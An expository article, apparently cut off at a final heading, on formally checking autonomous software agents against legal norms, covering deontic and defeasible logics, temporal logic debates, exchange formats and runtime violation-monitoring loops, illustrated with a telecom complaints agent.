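# Checking Autonomous Software Agents Against Machine-Readable Norms, Before Deployment and at Run Time

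## What does it mean to check a software agent against norms?

A software agent is a program that pursues goals on behalf of a person or an organisation and decides at least partly for itself which actions to take. Checking an agent against norms means comparing what it does, or could do, with rules about what it must, must not or may do. The rules can come from a statute, a contract or a company policy. If someone writes them in a formal language, a second program can work out which rules apply at a given moment, whether the agent has broken one, and what follows if it has.

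Social scientists use the word "norm" more widely, for any behaviour that a group expects of its members. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms* (2018), distinguish legal, social, moral and rational norms. Legal norms suit a machine best because an identifiable body issues them in writing and attaches penalties to them, whereas nobody drafts the customs of a workplace. Contracts and licences are similar to legal norms. A company can write and monitor them itself, though it may need a court to enforce them.

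### An agent that handles complaints

Suppose a telephone company hands its complaints inbox to an agent. The agent reads emails, replies to customers, opens and closes complaint files, and can pass unpaid bills on for debt collection. Three norms apply to it:

- N1: acknowledge an emailed complaint within 2 working days of receiving it.
- N2: take no debt-collection step on a disputed amount while the complaint about it is open.
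- N3 (invented for the example): if the agent misses N1, credit the customer 20 dollars within 5 days; if it misses that too, report the case to a supervisor.

N1 and N2 follow the Australian telecommunications consumer code of 2012. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, uses several of the code's clauses as illustrations. The two-day limit has since moved to the *Telecommunications (Consumer Complaints Handling) Industry Standard 2018* (2018), issued by the industry's regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). That standard is still in force, in a version dated 1 January 2026. The clause behind N2 remains almost unchanged in Communications Alliance's *Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code* (2019), which the industry drafts for itself. In October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, ACMA rejected the industry's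 revised version and gave notice that the 2019 text needed to be fixed.

N2 simplifies the code's ban, which applies only where the company knows the customer is still dissatisfied and where the company, the industry ombudsman or another recognised body is investigating the dispute.

Although N1 is only one line long, it depends on two definitions. Under the ACMA standard, a complaint is an expression of dissatisfaction to which the customer explicitly or implicitly expects a response. A first report of a fault counts as a complaint only if the customer wants it to. An email about dropped calls could therefore be a complaint or just a fault report, and ACMA's *How telcos must handle complaints* tells companies to ask the customer when in doubt. The definition of a working day excludes public holidays at the customer's location, so an agent that does not know that location cannot compute its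 deadline.

### From an event to a violation

N1 creates an obligation, something the agent must do, and N2 creates a prohibition, something it must avoid. The same code also contains an example of permission, the third basic effect of a norm. If a customer disputes only part of a bill, the company may pursue the rest, and must tell the customer so.

Governatori defines permission as the absence of any obligation or prohibition to the contrary. Nobody can violate a permission, so permissions affect a compliance check only indirectly, for instance by establishing that no prohibition applies. He also treats the prohibition of an act as an obligation not to perform it, which is common in legal logic and lets a checker handle both as obligations.

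A norm is a standing rule that creates temporary obligations. N1, for example, creates a new obligation for each emailed complaint. An obligation is "in force" while it binds the agent. A violation is an event or state in which the agent fails to respect an obligation or prohibition in force.

Governatori makes this exact with traces. A trace is the ordered sequence of actions or events in one execution, together with the state of the world after each. For step *n* of a trace *t*, he writes State(*t*, *n*) for the facts that hold after that step and Force(*t*, *n*) for the obligations in force at that step. A violation is a mismatch between the two, and which mismatch counts depends on the type of obligation. The agent violates N2 if it takes even one debt-collection step while the complaint is open, but it violates N1 only if the whole period passes without an acknowledgement.

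Two components do the work. The monitor observes the running system and reports events, and the reasoner applies the formal norms to them. Take one complaint that arrives by email on a Monday, in a week without public holidays:

1. The monitor reports the email. The reasoner derives an obligation to acknowledge it by the end of Wednesday.
2. Wednesday ends and the agent has sent nothing. The reasoner records a violation of N1 and derives, from N3, an obligation to credit the customer 20 dollars within 5 days.
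3. On Friday the agent makes the credit. The monitor reports the payment, the reasoner marks the new obligation as fulfilled, and the supervisor never hears of the case.

The 20 dollars are a sanction, a consequence that the norms attach to a violation. They are also compensation, since paying them makes amends. But paying does not necessarily end the company's obligation. On Governatori's reading of the 2012 code, a company that misses the deadline still owes the customer an acknowledgement.

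Dastani and colleagues use "monitor" for both components together. Distinguishing them is useful because they fail in different ways. A monitor can miss an email that went to the wrong inbox, while a reasoner can receive every event and still reach a false conclusion because the rule is badly written.

*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) treats an agent in commerce as the representative of a principal, the person or organisation that must answer for what the agent does. The paper compares the agent to an accountant who prepares a government filing. The business owner remains subject to the filing rules unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. Sanctioning the complaints agent therefore usually means imposing a cost or a duty on the telephone company. ACMA's actual sanctions, which range from a formal warning to court proceedings, also fall on the company.

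### Why a norm is not a program constraint

Programs contain many rules that are not norms in this sense. For example, a database may reject any booking that ends before it begins. Because the invalid booking is never stored, no one needs to decide what should happen after a violation.

An agent can violate a norm without making the process inconsistent or forcing it to end, and Governatori treats this as what sets norms apart. An ordinary specification only has to sort executions into correct and incorrect ones, but a formal language for norms must also express what applies after a violation. N3, for example, has an effect only in executions where the agent has already broken N1. To Noriega and colleagues, a rule that the agent cannot violate looks less like a norm than like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy.

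Norms also have exceptions that their drafters did not list. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The car violates the norm, but most people would want the fine waived. Checking a norm involves a step that checking a database constraint does not. The paper points out that someone has to judge whether the facts meet the norm's conditions, and settle any conflict with other norms, before concluding that an obligation really applied.

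### Before deployment, during the run, and afterwards

The company can check its agent before it deals with customers, while it works, or later from the logs. Each check uses the same norms but examines different material.

Checking before deployment, or advance verification, needs a formal model of the system that specifies the tasks, the orders in which they can occur, and the effect of each task on the world. A program generates the possible traces from this model. Governatori's introductory example starts with task A and continues either with C alone or with B followed by D and E in either order. That gives three traces (A-C, A-B-D-E and A-B-E-D), and the checker tests each of them. In a model of the complaints process, the checker might find a branch that sends every overdue bill to debt collection without looking for an open complaint. The company then learns of the breach of N2 before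 it harms a customer.

According to Dastani and colleagues, this method does not work when no specification of the system is available, as in an open marketplace where strangers bring their own agents. The same is true when a specification exists but the method requires too much computation.

Checking during the run avoids both difficulties because it requires no knowledge of the agent's internals. It needs a stream of observable events and, for norms with deadlines, a clock. An agent violates N1 by failing to act in time, so no action marks the moment of violation. ComMon, a monitoring tool that Dastani and colleagues describe, therefore records clock ticks as events alongside the agents' messages and actions.

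An audit after the fact needs a log. Governatori proposes replaying the log one case at a time through the same algorithm that checks the model, to establish whether each case was compliant. The audit therefore depends on what the log contains. ACMA expects companies to keep records that show how they followed the complaints rules, including copies of all correspondence about a complaint, which is enough to audit N1. ACMA's list of required contents does not mention debt-collection steps, so an auditor of N2 would also want the billing system's log.

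Specialists in corporate compliance divide the field differently, into preventative, detective and corrective approaches. Preventative approaches correspond to advance verification. Detective approaches identify breaches after they have occurred, through manual audits or automated reports, so they include log audits. They also include checking during the run, which detects breaches with a much shorter delay. Corrective approaches limit the consequences of a breach, for example once an authority has placed the company under scrutiny. They respond to the result of a check, and N3 is a small example.

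Governatori favours preventing violations over detecting them, because companies tend to hard-code their detective checks one by one until there are too many to maintain as the law changes. This is a good objection to hard-coded checks, but a much weaker one to a reasoner that keeps the norms in a separate set of rules. His own proposal uses one such set before, during and after the run. He also suggests that advance verification could remove the need for monitoring where software executes every task and implements the model faithfully. That condition is demanding, and there is little reason to assume that an agent that picks its own next step will meet it.

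### Blocking a violation or responding to it

The company can prevent the agent from breaking N2 by putting a gate in front of the debt-collection function, so that any call concerning a disputed amount fails while the complaint is open. Making a violation impossible by blocking the forbidden action is called regimentation. Enforcement leaves the violation possible, detects it and responds, usually with a sanction. Noriega and colleagues call enforcement "regulation" and credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot.

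How far regimentation can go depends on what the software controls. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank's system can guarantee that an account never becomes overdrawn, but it cannot prevent a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

N1 raises another difficulty because it forbids no action that could be blocked. The company could satisfy N1 by programming the mail server to acknowledge every message on arrival, but this takes the task away from the agent and works only because an acknowledgement requires no thought. ACMA also wants a proposed resolution within 10 working days, which a mail server cannot supply.

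The limits are even stricter for norms about physical conditions. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) considers agents that control heating, with a verifier that checks each agent's commands before they reach the equipment. The verifier can stop a command that would take a room outside its permitted temperature range, but it cannot guarantee the temperature, because the weather may differ from the forecast or the model of the building may be wrong. Ghoroghi therefore asks for a certified fallback whenever the verifier refuses a command, and for monitoring after every command it lets through.

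Where blocking is feasible, its advantage is that the customer never receives the debt collector's letter. But Slavkovik and colleagues warn against replacing norms with constraints wherever digital systems make that easy. They argue that constraints can fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. A system that removes people's ability to disobey can infringe their rights and make society less safe. It also removes a source of information, since repeated disobedience may be a sign of a bad norm.

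They support this with philosophical analysis and invented cases rather than experiments. The appeal to rights concerns people, so it hardly applies to a telephone company's own software, but the argument from unforeseen situations does. If a clerk forgets to close a complaint file, the gate for N2 will block a lawful collection step while the file stays open, and the agent cannot bypass it.

Designers of real systems usually combine the two. Noriega and colleagues describe online marketplaces and hospital information systems that hard-wire most of their conventions and leave some open to violation. The balance depends on practical matters such as cost, trust and liability. Monitoring is important for the conventions that agents can still violate.

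### Where the subject comes from

One line of research began with multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact without a common designer or goal. In the 1990s, researchers looked to norms and conventions to coordinate these programs, and a system controlled and coordinated by norms came to be called a "normative multi-agent system". The main technology to come out of this research was the electronic institution, which Ghoroghi describes as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, plus software that admits agents and applies sanctions.

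Early institutions relied heavily on regimentation. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) objected that existing implementations mostly constrained the agents' behaviour and so severely limited their autonomy, and they proposed an extension for flexible enforcement. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treated the choice between regimentation and enforcement as part of the general design problem of getting agents to comply with the norms their designer has specified. As late as 2018, Dastani and colleagues found that most architectures for normative systems assumed a monitor but few implemented one.

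The other line of work came from businesses that had to obey regulations. Researchers studied process models, which are diagrams of tasks and decision points, to find out whether a company that followed the diagram would break the law. Regorous, Governatori's compliance checker, was tested on the 2012 complaints rules some months before the rules took effect.

The two lines differ in what they check for compliance. Ghoroghi draws the contrast for buildings, where automated code checking verifies a design document once, before construction, while agents that make decisions every day need continuous checks on their behaviour. He also observes that the builders of governance frameworks for language-model agents have recently begun to reconstruct parts of the older multi-agent theory while engaging only partly with it.

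## How is a norm written so that a machine can reason with it?

A program that tested N1 and N2 the same way would get one of them wrong, because it takes only one act to satisfy N1 and only one to break N2. A formal notation has to capture this difference and handle exceptions, which are common in law.

### Kinds of obligation

Governatori classifies obligations by comparing State(*t*, *n*), the facts after step *n* of a trace *t*, with Force(*t*, *n*), the obligations in force at that step. An obligation with content *o*, such as "the company has acknowledged the complaint", is in force from step *n* to step *m* if *o* belongs to Force at each of those steps, but not at the step just before *n* or just after *m*.

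| Type | In force | Condition for a violation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | at step *n* only | *o* is not in State(*t*, *n*) | acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately |
| Achievement, non-preemptive | from *n* to *m* | *o* is not in State(*t*, *k*) for any *k* from *n* to *m* | acknowledge an emailed complaint within 2 working days |
| Achievement, preemptive | from *n* to *m* | *o* is not in State(*t*, *k*) for any *k* up to *m*, including steps before *n* | report a movement of cash at any time before it takes place |
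| Maintenance | from *n* to *m* | *o* is missing from State(*t*, *k*) for at least one *k* from *n* to *m* | take no debt-collection step while the complaint is open |
| Perdurant | from *n* to *m*, with a deadline *k* in between | *o* is not in State(*t*, *j*) for any *j* up to *k* | acknowledge the complaint, even if late |

Achievement and maintenance obligations come into force and lapse in the same way, and differ only in what counts as a violation. An agent violates an achievement obligation if it never meets the required condition while the obligation is in force, and a maintenance obligation if it fails to meet the condition at even one step during that time.

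An achievement obligation is preemptive if the agent can meet it before it comes into force. Governatori's example is a clause of Australia's 2006 anti-money-laundering act that lets a person report a cash movement at any time before it happens. N1 cannot be preemptive, because an agent cannot acknowledge a complaint before it arrives.

A perdurant obligation remains in force after it is violated. Governatori's explanation makes clear that he intends the violation to occur when the deadline, step *k*, passes with *o* still undone. His formula, however, allows *k* to be any step inside the interval, so nearly any delay would count as a violation. The table follows his explanation.

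N1 is therefore a non-preemptive achievement obligation. The 2012 code places it under a general duty to acknowledge complaints, which Governatori classifies as perdurant, so the company still owes the customer an acknowledgement after Wednesday night. N2 is a maintenance obligation with negative content, written ¬collect ("no debt-collection step"). A neighbouring rule in ACMA's complaints standard is of the same type. Under that rule, a company must not start legal proceedings over the subject of a complaint while still handling the complaint internally.

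Here are both norms on one trace, in which the agent obeys N1 and breaks N2:

| Step | Event | State | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: a customer disputes a bill by email | open, ¬ack, ¬collect | ack, ¬collect |
| 2 | Tuesday: the agent sends the bill to a debt collector | open, ¬ack, collect | ack, ¬collect |
| 3 | Wednesday: the agent acknowledges the complaint | open, ack, ¬collect | ack, ¬collect |
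| 4 | A week later: the agent closes the resolved complaint | ¬open, ack, ¬collect | (empty) |

Both obligations are in force from step 1 to step 3. The acknowledgement appears in State at step 3, so the agent has met N1. It has violated the other obligation because ¬collect is missing from State at step 2, and nothing it does on Wednesday can change that.

Under these definitions, the violation condition for N2 tests whether ¬collect is absent, not whether collect is present. A step whose record contains nothing about debt collection therefore counts as a violation. Whoever prepares the data must either record ¬collect explicitly or have the program assume it by default.

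Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, reject the view that a prohibition is just an obligation with negative content. Their example is an Italian rule that bars libraries from lending a DVD until two years after its release. They argue that a single act can fulfil an obligation, whereas a library does not fulfil this prohibition by refraining once. The objection is sound against a system with only one kind of obligation, but much weaker against Governatori's, because a maintenance obligation already requires the library to refrain at every step.

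How much these distinctions matter depends on the text. A notation limited to "always" and "never" could not have expressed most of the complaints chapter of the 2012 code, for example. When Governatori's team translated the chapter by hand, they found 90 distinct achievement obligations (41 of them preemptive), 11 maintenance obligations, 7 prohibitions, 5 punctual obligations and 9 permissions.

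### Defeasible deontic logic

The monitor or a model of the system supplies State, but a reasoner has to work out Force from the norms. Governatori does this with defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligation and permission, and a defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless contrary evidence, such as an undefeated rule for the opposite conclusion, blocks it.

A rule has a name, a list of conditions and a conclusion:

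*r*: *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ ⇒ *c*

A subscript on the arrow marks the kind of conclusion, with ⇒O for an obligation and ⇒P for a permission. Governatori's compliance checker uses a version with finer labels, such as [OM] for a maintenance obligation and [OANPP] for an achievement obligation that is non-preemptive and perdurant.

Legal texts also contain definitions, which become rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of traffic law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A program can recognise the permission as an exception only if it also has the rule that turning right counts as proceeding. Neufeld writes such definitions as strict rules, which have no exceptions. In the complaints chapter, 33 of the 176 rules define terms. N2 would also need a few definitions, for instance that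 passing a bill to a collection agency counts as a debt-collection step.

When two rules with opposite conclusions both apply, a superiority relation determines which one prevails. Somebody has to write this relation as a list of pairs such as *r*₂ > *r*₁. The list can be short; the complaints chapter needed seven pairs.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, compare the proof procedure to an argument. Unless the given facts already settle the question, the reasoner proves an obligation as follows:

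1. It finds an applicable rule for the obligation, meaning one whose conditions all hold.
2. It lists every rule for the opposite.
3. It discards each opposing rule that has a condition that fails, and defeats each of the others with an applicable rule that ranks above it.

The proof fails if any opposing rule survives. The reasoner records this failure as a separate result, so a rule can have "there is no obligation to pay" as a condition.

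### An exception to N2

Beagle's *Credit Management Policy*, published by an Australian telecommunications provider, rules out credit management on disputed amounts but also reserves the right to suspend a service immediately on suspicion of fraud. Suppose the telephone company in the example goes further and allows debt collection on a disputed amount if it suspects fraud. (The exception is invented, and the real code might not allow it.) The company's rules are then:

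- *r*₁: openComplaint, disputedAmount ⇒O ¬collect
- *r*₂: suspectedFraud ⇒P collect
- *r*₂ > *r*₁

In an ordinary dispute, the facts are openComplaint and disputedAmount, so *r*₁ applies. The reasoner discards *r*₂, the only rule for the opposite conclusion, because nobody suspects fraud, so the prohibition is in force.

When the facts also include suspectedFraud, *r*₁ still applies, but so does *r*₂, and no rule against collection ranks above *r*₂, so the proof of the prohibition fails. The reasoner then tries to prove the permission. *r*₂ supports it and defeats *r*₁, which opposes it, so the agent may send the bill to the debt collector.

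The company can later restrict the exception without rewriting the existing rules. If it decides that an investigation by the industry ombudsman should stop all collection, it adds *r*₃: ombudsmanInvestigating ⇒O ¬collect, and ranks *r*₃ above *r*₂. In a case with both suspected fraud and an investigation, *r*₃ defeats *r*₂, so collection is prohibited again.

This modularity is the main attraction of the notation. *r*₁ stays as short as the clause it came from, however many exceptions are added. Horner and colleagues mark down a language model's translation of another complaints rule for ignoring this modularity. The code forbids companies to close a complaint, except with the customer's consent or after certain steps. The model wrote the negation of every exception into the conditions of the prohibition, when "there is a complaint" would have been enough.

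One easy mistake with such rules is to write the exception as an obligation. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a ban on U-turns at traffic lights and a sign that allows them. If the rule for the sign creates an obligation and outranks the ban, every driver who sees the sign must turn round. Written this way, *r*₂ would oblige the agent to call in the debt collectors whenever it suspected fraud.

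The other mistake is to leave out the ranking. Without *r*₂ > *r*₁, a case of suspected fraud leaves two applicable rules and no way to choose between them. The logic is sceptical, which means that it then derives neither a prohibition nor an explicit permission. Governatori and colleagues describe the same deadlock between a rule against vehicles in a park and a rule that requires them to enter in an emergency. Since nothing forbids the act, a violation checker will let it pass. For N2, wrongly allowing an act is more dangerous than wrongly blocking it. A company would be wise to have its software report every unresolved conflict to a person instead of treating the result as permission.

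Governatori and colleagues call an act weakly permitted if the reasoner cannot prove that it is prohibited, and strongly permitted if a norm explicitly permits it. A strong permission can override a prohibition, as in their example from Australian consumer credit law, which forbids anyone to engage in credit activities but permits licence holders to do so. It can also be a condition for an obligation, as in one of Governatori's rules, where a restaurant that has permission to sell alcohol must display its licence.

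If the facts are consistent and the superiority relation has no cycles, the reasoner can never prove that the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. This is partly because it draws no conclusion when a conflict between rules is unresolved. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the rule set. Neither property protects a company from a badly translated clause.

### Exchange formats, ontologies and answer sets

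Several other notations can express at least some of this, including two standards for exchanging rules between organisations. One is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium recommendation since 2018. It expresses permissions, prohibitions and obligations concerning digital assets, with limits on time or place. For example, a photographer could attach an ODRL rule to a picture to prohibit its use in advertising.

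Roshankish and Fornara wrote in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms* that ODRL had no formal semantics at the time, so a program could not automatically check compliance with its policies. Fornara and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2021, and added that each ODRL policy has to name a specific party. N1 applies to whichever company receives a complaint, so it would need a separate policy for each company. Researchers have tried to give ODRL a formal semantics by translating an extended version of it into languages that have one.

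LegalRuleML, from the standards body OASIS, is a language for exchanging legal rules between systems. Governatori takes his definitions of obligation, prohibition and permission from the LegalRuleML working group's glossary. Exchange formats and reasoning logics therefore complement each other. For example, a regulator could publish a code of rules in LegalRuleML, and a company could load it into a defeasible reasoner.

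Fornara and colleagues instead build on the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which describes classes of things and the relations between them. OWL is well suited to the definitions that N2 needs. If playing an audio file is defined as a way of using it, an OWL reasoner can infer that someone who plays the file has violated a ban on using it.

However, OWL alone cannot detect a missed deadline. It makes an open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the database may still be true, so an OWL reasoner cannot conclude that the agent sent no acknowledgement just because none is recorded. Fornara and colleagues therefore add production rules, which are instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do this", to declare the violation once the deadline has passed.

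Their model, T-NORM, treats a permission as an exception to a prohibition, not as a separate category, and an exemption as an exception to an obligation. Some exceptions prevent a norm from taking effect at all, so an ambulance that enters Milan's restricted traffic zone never owes the 6-euro charge. Others depend on who performs the act; a teacher, for example, may borrow any DVD. A third group depends on an unrelated event, such as a fire that allows a person in quarantine to leave the house. The fraud exception to N2 is in this third group, because the suspicion is separate from both the complaint and the debt collection. T-NORM gives exceptions priority over norms, and exceptions to exceptions priority over those. This works like a superiority relation with a fixed order, but it helps less when two norms of equal standing conflict. *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic*, by Casini, Meyer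 and colleagues, instead builds exceptions, conditional obligations and permissions into the family of logics on which OWL is based.

Answer set programming (ASP) has fewer built-in limits. A programmer writes rules, and a solver computes the sets of conclusions that satisfy them, called answer sets. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) uses ASP to encode legal rules while keeping the program close to the structure of the legal text. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses weak constraints, which the solver may break for a penalty. The solver looks for the answer set with the lowest total penalty, so a programmer can rank violations by seriousness. This helps when an agent cannot obey all its norms and has to choose the least bad option.

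Plain answer set programming is general, but it has no notion of obligation, so each project must define its own. Cabalar and Moar's tool, deolingo, reduces this work by adding operators for obligations with exceptions and distinguishing explicit from implicit permission. Answer set programming can also implement defeasible deontic logic, which makes the choice between them less stark. Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, wrote the whole logic as an answer set program and measured its performance on a set of benchmarks.

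### Can temporal logic express norms?

The remaining candidate, linear temporal logic (LTL), is the one software engineers know best. It describes a run of a system with operators such as G ("always from now on") and F ("at some point from now on"). Engineers use it to verify large industrial systems through model checking. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, suspects that this success explains why so many researchers began to write norms in LTL, but argues that it may be the wrong tool.

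Governatori's objection starts from the natural translation of norms into LTL, which uses G for a maintenance obligation, because it must hold throughout, and F for an achievement obligation, because it must hold at least once. Like most logicians, he treats permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary. If "must always refrain from *a*" is G¬*a*, then "may do *a*" is ¬G¬*a*, which in LTL is equivalent to F*a*. The translation therefore gives "the agent may collect the debt" the same meaning as "the agent must collect the debt at some point".

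Violations also become impossible to describe. If G¬*a* means that *a* is forbidden, then "*a* is forbidden and the agent does *a*" is a contradiction, so a rule that penalizes this combination can never take effect.

Governatori supports the argument with a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law. It forbids an organisation to collect personal information (*A*) without a court order (*C*). Destroying illegally collected information before anyone accesses it (*B*) makes amends. The act also forbids the collection of medical information (*D*) unless the organisation has permission to collect personal information. To avoid the contradiction, he introduces an operator ⊗, where ¬*A* ⊗ *B* means that either *A* never happens or *B* follows it. He then writes:

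- ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*): without a court order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it.
- *C* → F*A*: a court order permits the collection of personal information.
- G¬*A* → G¬*D*: if personal information is off limits, so is medical information.
- F*A* → F*D*: permission to collect the one brings permission to collect the other.

Now an organisation with no court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information. It has made amends for *A*, but it never had permission to collect *A*, so it didn't have permission to collect *D* either. About a dozen legal professionals whom Governatori consulted, including judges, agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. Yet the run satisfies all four formulas. The third is trivially true because the organisation collected personal information, which makes G¬*A* false,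 and a conditional with a false first half is true.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that this refutes only a bad translation. Nobody should write "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They leave obligation and permission out of the language and describe the violating runs directly:

F(¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F*B*)))

In words, at some point there is no court order and the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. Similar formulas describe the runs that comply fully and those in which the organisation has made amends for every violation. Each possible run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas, and the disputed run is classified as a violation, as the lawyers said it should be.

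Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can express these norms. Governatori had conceded the point in his own paper, where he wrote that he had shown the failure of one formalisation, not of LTL itself. But he thought the alternative useless, because if people derive the formulas from traces they have already judged to be legal, checking those traces again can reveal nothing. That criticism does not apply to Alechina and colleagues, who derive their formulas from the text of the act, so a program can apply them to runs that no lawyer has looked at.

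Another part of his complaint still holds. Before writing the formula above, someone had to work out that permission to collect medical information depends on permission to collect personal information, which in turn depends on a court order. The formula contains only the result, ¬*C*. Suppose parliament amends the act so that the customer's consent also permits the collection of personal information. In defeasible logic, the company adds one permission rule and ranks it above the prohibition, and permission to collect medical information follows automatically. In LTL, someone has to trace the consequences by hand and change *C* in six places across the three formulas. An abbreviation for "authorised" would reduce the editing, but someone would still have to work out what it should include.

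Other researchers keep the temporal operators and add explicit deontic ones. *Governing Governance* (2017) calls this approach common and gives the example O(α < ρ < δ), which means that once α holds, someone must do ρ before δ. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) puts a temporal formula inside an "ought" operator, which separates what the agent ought to do from what it does. Its obligations follow from the rewards that a designer sets for the agent, so the method is a poor fit for a company that has to obey rules written by someone else.

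*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) stays closer to law and explicitly labels each violation with the norm violated. An act is forbidden under a norm if doing it leads to a violation of that norm in every next step. This removes the contradiction that troubled Governatori, because a forbidden act can now occur and is marked as a violation. F also no longer has to stand for permission.

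The markers also create two problems. In this system, an obligation to do two things before a deadline does not imply an obligation to do each of them. An agent also cannot have two obligations with different deadlines at the same time. This is a serious defect for N1, because a company that receives one complaint on Monday and another on Tuesday has two such obligations. Treating each complaint as a separately labelled norm might avoid the second problem, but it would require a formula for every complaint.

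An engineer with a single stable norm need not worry about any of this. G(open → ¬collect) works well as a test for N2 until someone adds exceptions, and Neufeld likewise considers LTL ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms. Governatori's own violation conditions also resemble temporal logic, since "at every step from *n* to *m*" and "at some step from *n* to *m*" are the kind of conditions that G and F express. But LTL lacks a way to compute Force from a body of rules with permissions and exceptions. A company could use a defeasible reasoner to compute Force and temporal formulas for the tests over time.

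## How does a reasoner detect a violation while the agent runs?

While an agent runs, the facts and the obligations in force both keep changing, and the reasoner has to keep up with them. Most published systems use some version of this loop:

1. An event arrives, such as an email, a payment or a tick of the clock.
2. The program adds the event to its record of the world.
3. It compares the record with the condition that activates each norm. Where one matches, it creates an obligation or prohibition for this particular case, and notes whom it binds (the debtor) and until when.
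4. It checks every obligation and prohibition that is still open, and marks those that someone has now fulfilled or violated.
5. It waits for the next event.

Researchers have built this loop with many formalisms. Dastani and colleagues list temporal logic, ontologies, production rules, Petri nets and the event calculus, among others. The systems differ mainly in what they store about each case and what they report before the outcome is clear.

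### Norms and their instances

Each emailed complaint creates a new obligation under N1, so a program cannot store a single status for the norm. It has to treat N1 as a template and create a separate instance for each complaint.

Alvarez-Napagao's doctoral thesis, *Bringing social reality to Multiagent and Service architectures* (2015), gives norms and their instances separate life cycles. A norm starts out valid. Once repealed, it is "in transition", meaning it creates no new instances but the program still tracks the old ones. If the company repealed N1 on a Tuesday, it would still have to acknowledge Monday's complaints.

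The life cycle of an instance depends on five conditions, which the thesis illustrates with a ban on running red lights:

- Activation: someone starts driving. The program fills in the driver's name and creates an instance for that person.
- Maintenance: the driver does not cross a red light. If this condition fails, the instance becomes violated.
- Deactivation: the driver stops driving, which closes the instance.
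- Repair: the driver pays a fine of 100.
- Timeout: if the driver has not paid by a set time, the instance counts as failed.

In the first version of this life cycle, a repaired instance becomes active again, so the program can detect a second red-light violation on the same trip. The thesis later drops this return to the active state. It expresses the life cycle in linear temporal logic so that planning software can use the same norms, and it argues that this logic cannot express a loop between two states. As a workaround, the system can create a new instance after each violation.

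### The Milan charge in T-NORM

T-NORM, the model by Fornara and colleagues, shows the whole loop in detail. Its main example is the charge for driving into Milan's restricted traffic area: whoever enters between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. A norm in T-NORM is a rule with a second rule nested inside it. In simplified form, the Milan norm looks like this:

```
ON    a vehicle enters the area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.
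THEN  COMPUTE  deadline = time of entry + 24 hours
      CREATE   an obligation with the vehicle's owner as debtor
      ON       a payment of 6 euros to Milan for this entry
      BEFORE   the deadline
      THEN     the owner has fulfilled the obligation
      ELSE     the owner has violated it
```

The words "obligation" and "prohibition" have no special meaning in the program. To write a prohibition, a designer swaps the two outcomes, so that performing the act violates the norm and reaching the end of the period fulfils it. The BEFORE part is optional, but nobody can violate an obligation that has no deadline.

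T-NORM stores its data in two knowledge bases. The State Knowledge Base holds what has happened in the world, and the Deontic Knowledge Base holds the instances (which the paper calls deontic relations) and their status. The rules for norms write only to the Deontic Knowledge Base, so conclusions about norms cannot alter the record of events.

To run a norm, Fornara and colleagues translate it into three production rules, one each for activation, the regulated act and the passing of the deadline. Suppose a car enters the area at 10:15 on Tuesday:

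1. The program adds the entry to the State Knowledge Base, with the vehicle and the time.
2. An OWL reasoner adds any facts that follow from the new one.
3. The rule engine finds that the first production rule matches, because the entry is within the charging hours and no exception, such as the one for ambulances, applies. It creates an obligation for the car's owner, due at 10:15 on Wednesday.
4. If a payment for this entry arrives in time, the second rule marks the obligation as fulfilled.
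5. If Wednesday 10:15 comes and the obligation is still unfulfilled, the third rule marks it as violated. The deadline is itself an event in the knowledge base, so the rule needs no special treatment of time.

Writing the norm this precisely settles some questions that the plain-language sentence leaves open. Each entry creates its own obligation, so the owner of a car that enters twice in a day owes 12 euros, and each payment has to state which entry it is for. The formal rule also uses different variables for the owner and the payer, so a friend could pay and still fulfil the owner's obligation.

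Other norms create a single instance that covers many people. For the Italian rule on lending DVDs, T-NORM creates one general prohibition for each new DVD. That prohibition applies to every library in the country and can produce any number of violations.

The OWL reasoner's inferences in the second step affect obligations and permissions as well as bans. If the ontology defines selling as a way of transferring property, a sale fulfils an obligation to transfer a product, and a permission to transfer it is also a permission to sell it. For the complaints agent, a designer could define acknowledgements to include replies that propose a solution. A prompt reply of this kind would then satisfy N1 without a separate receipt.

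The loop assumes that events enter the knowledge base as they happen. If the mail server reported an acknowledgement an hour late, the deadline could pass in the meantime, and the third rule would record a violation that never occurred. With a small change, the loop can also run simulations. The program then moves the clock forward to the next significant moment instead of waiting for the next event.

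### Who reports the events?

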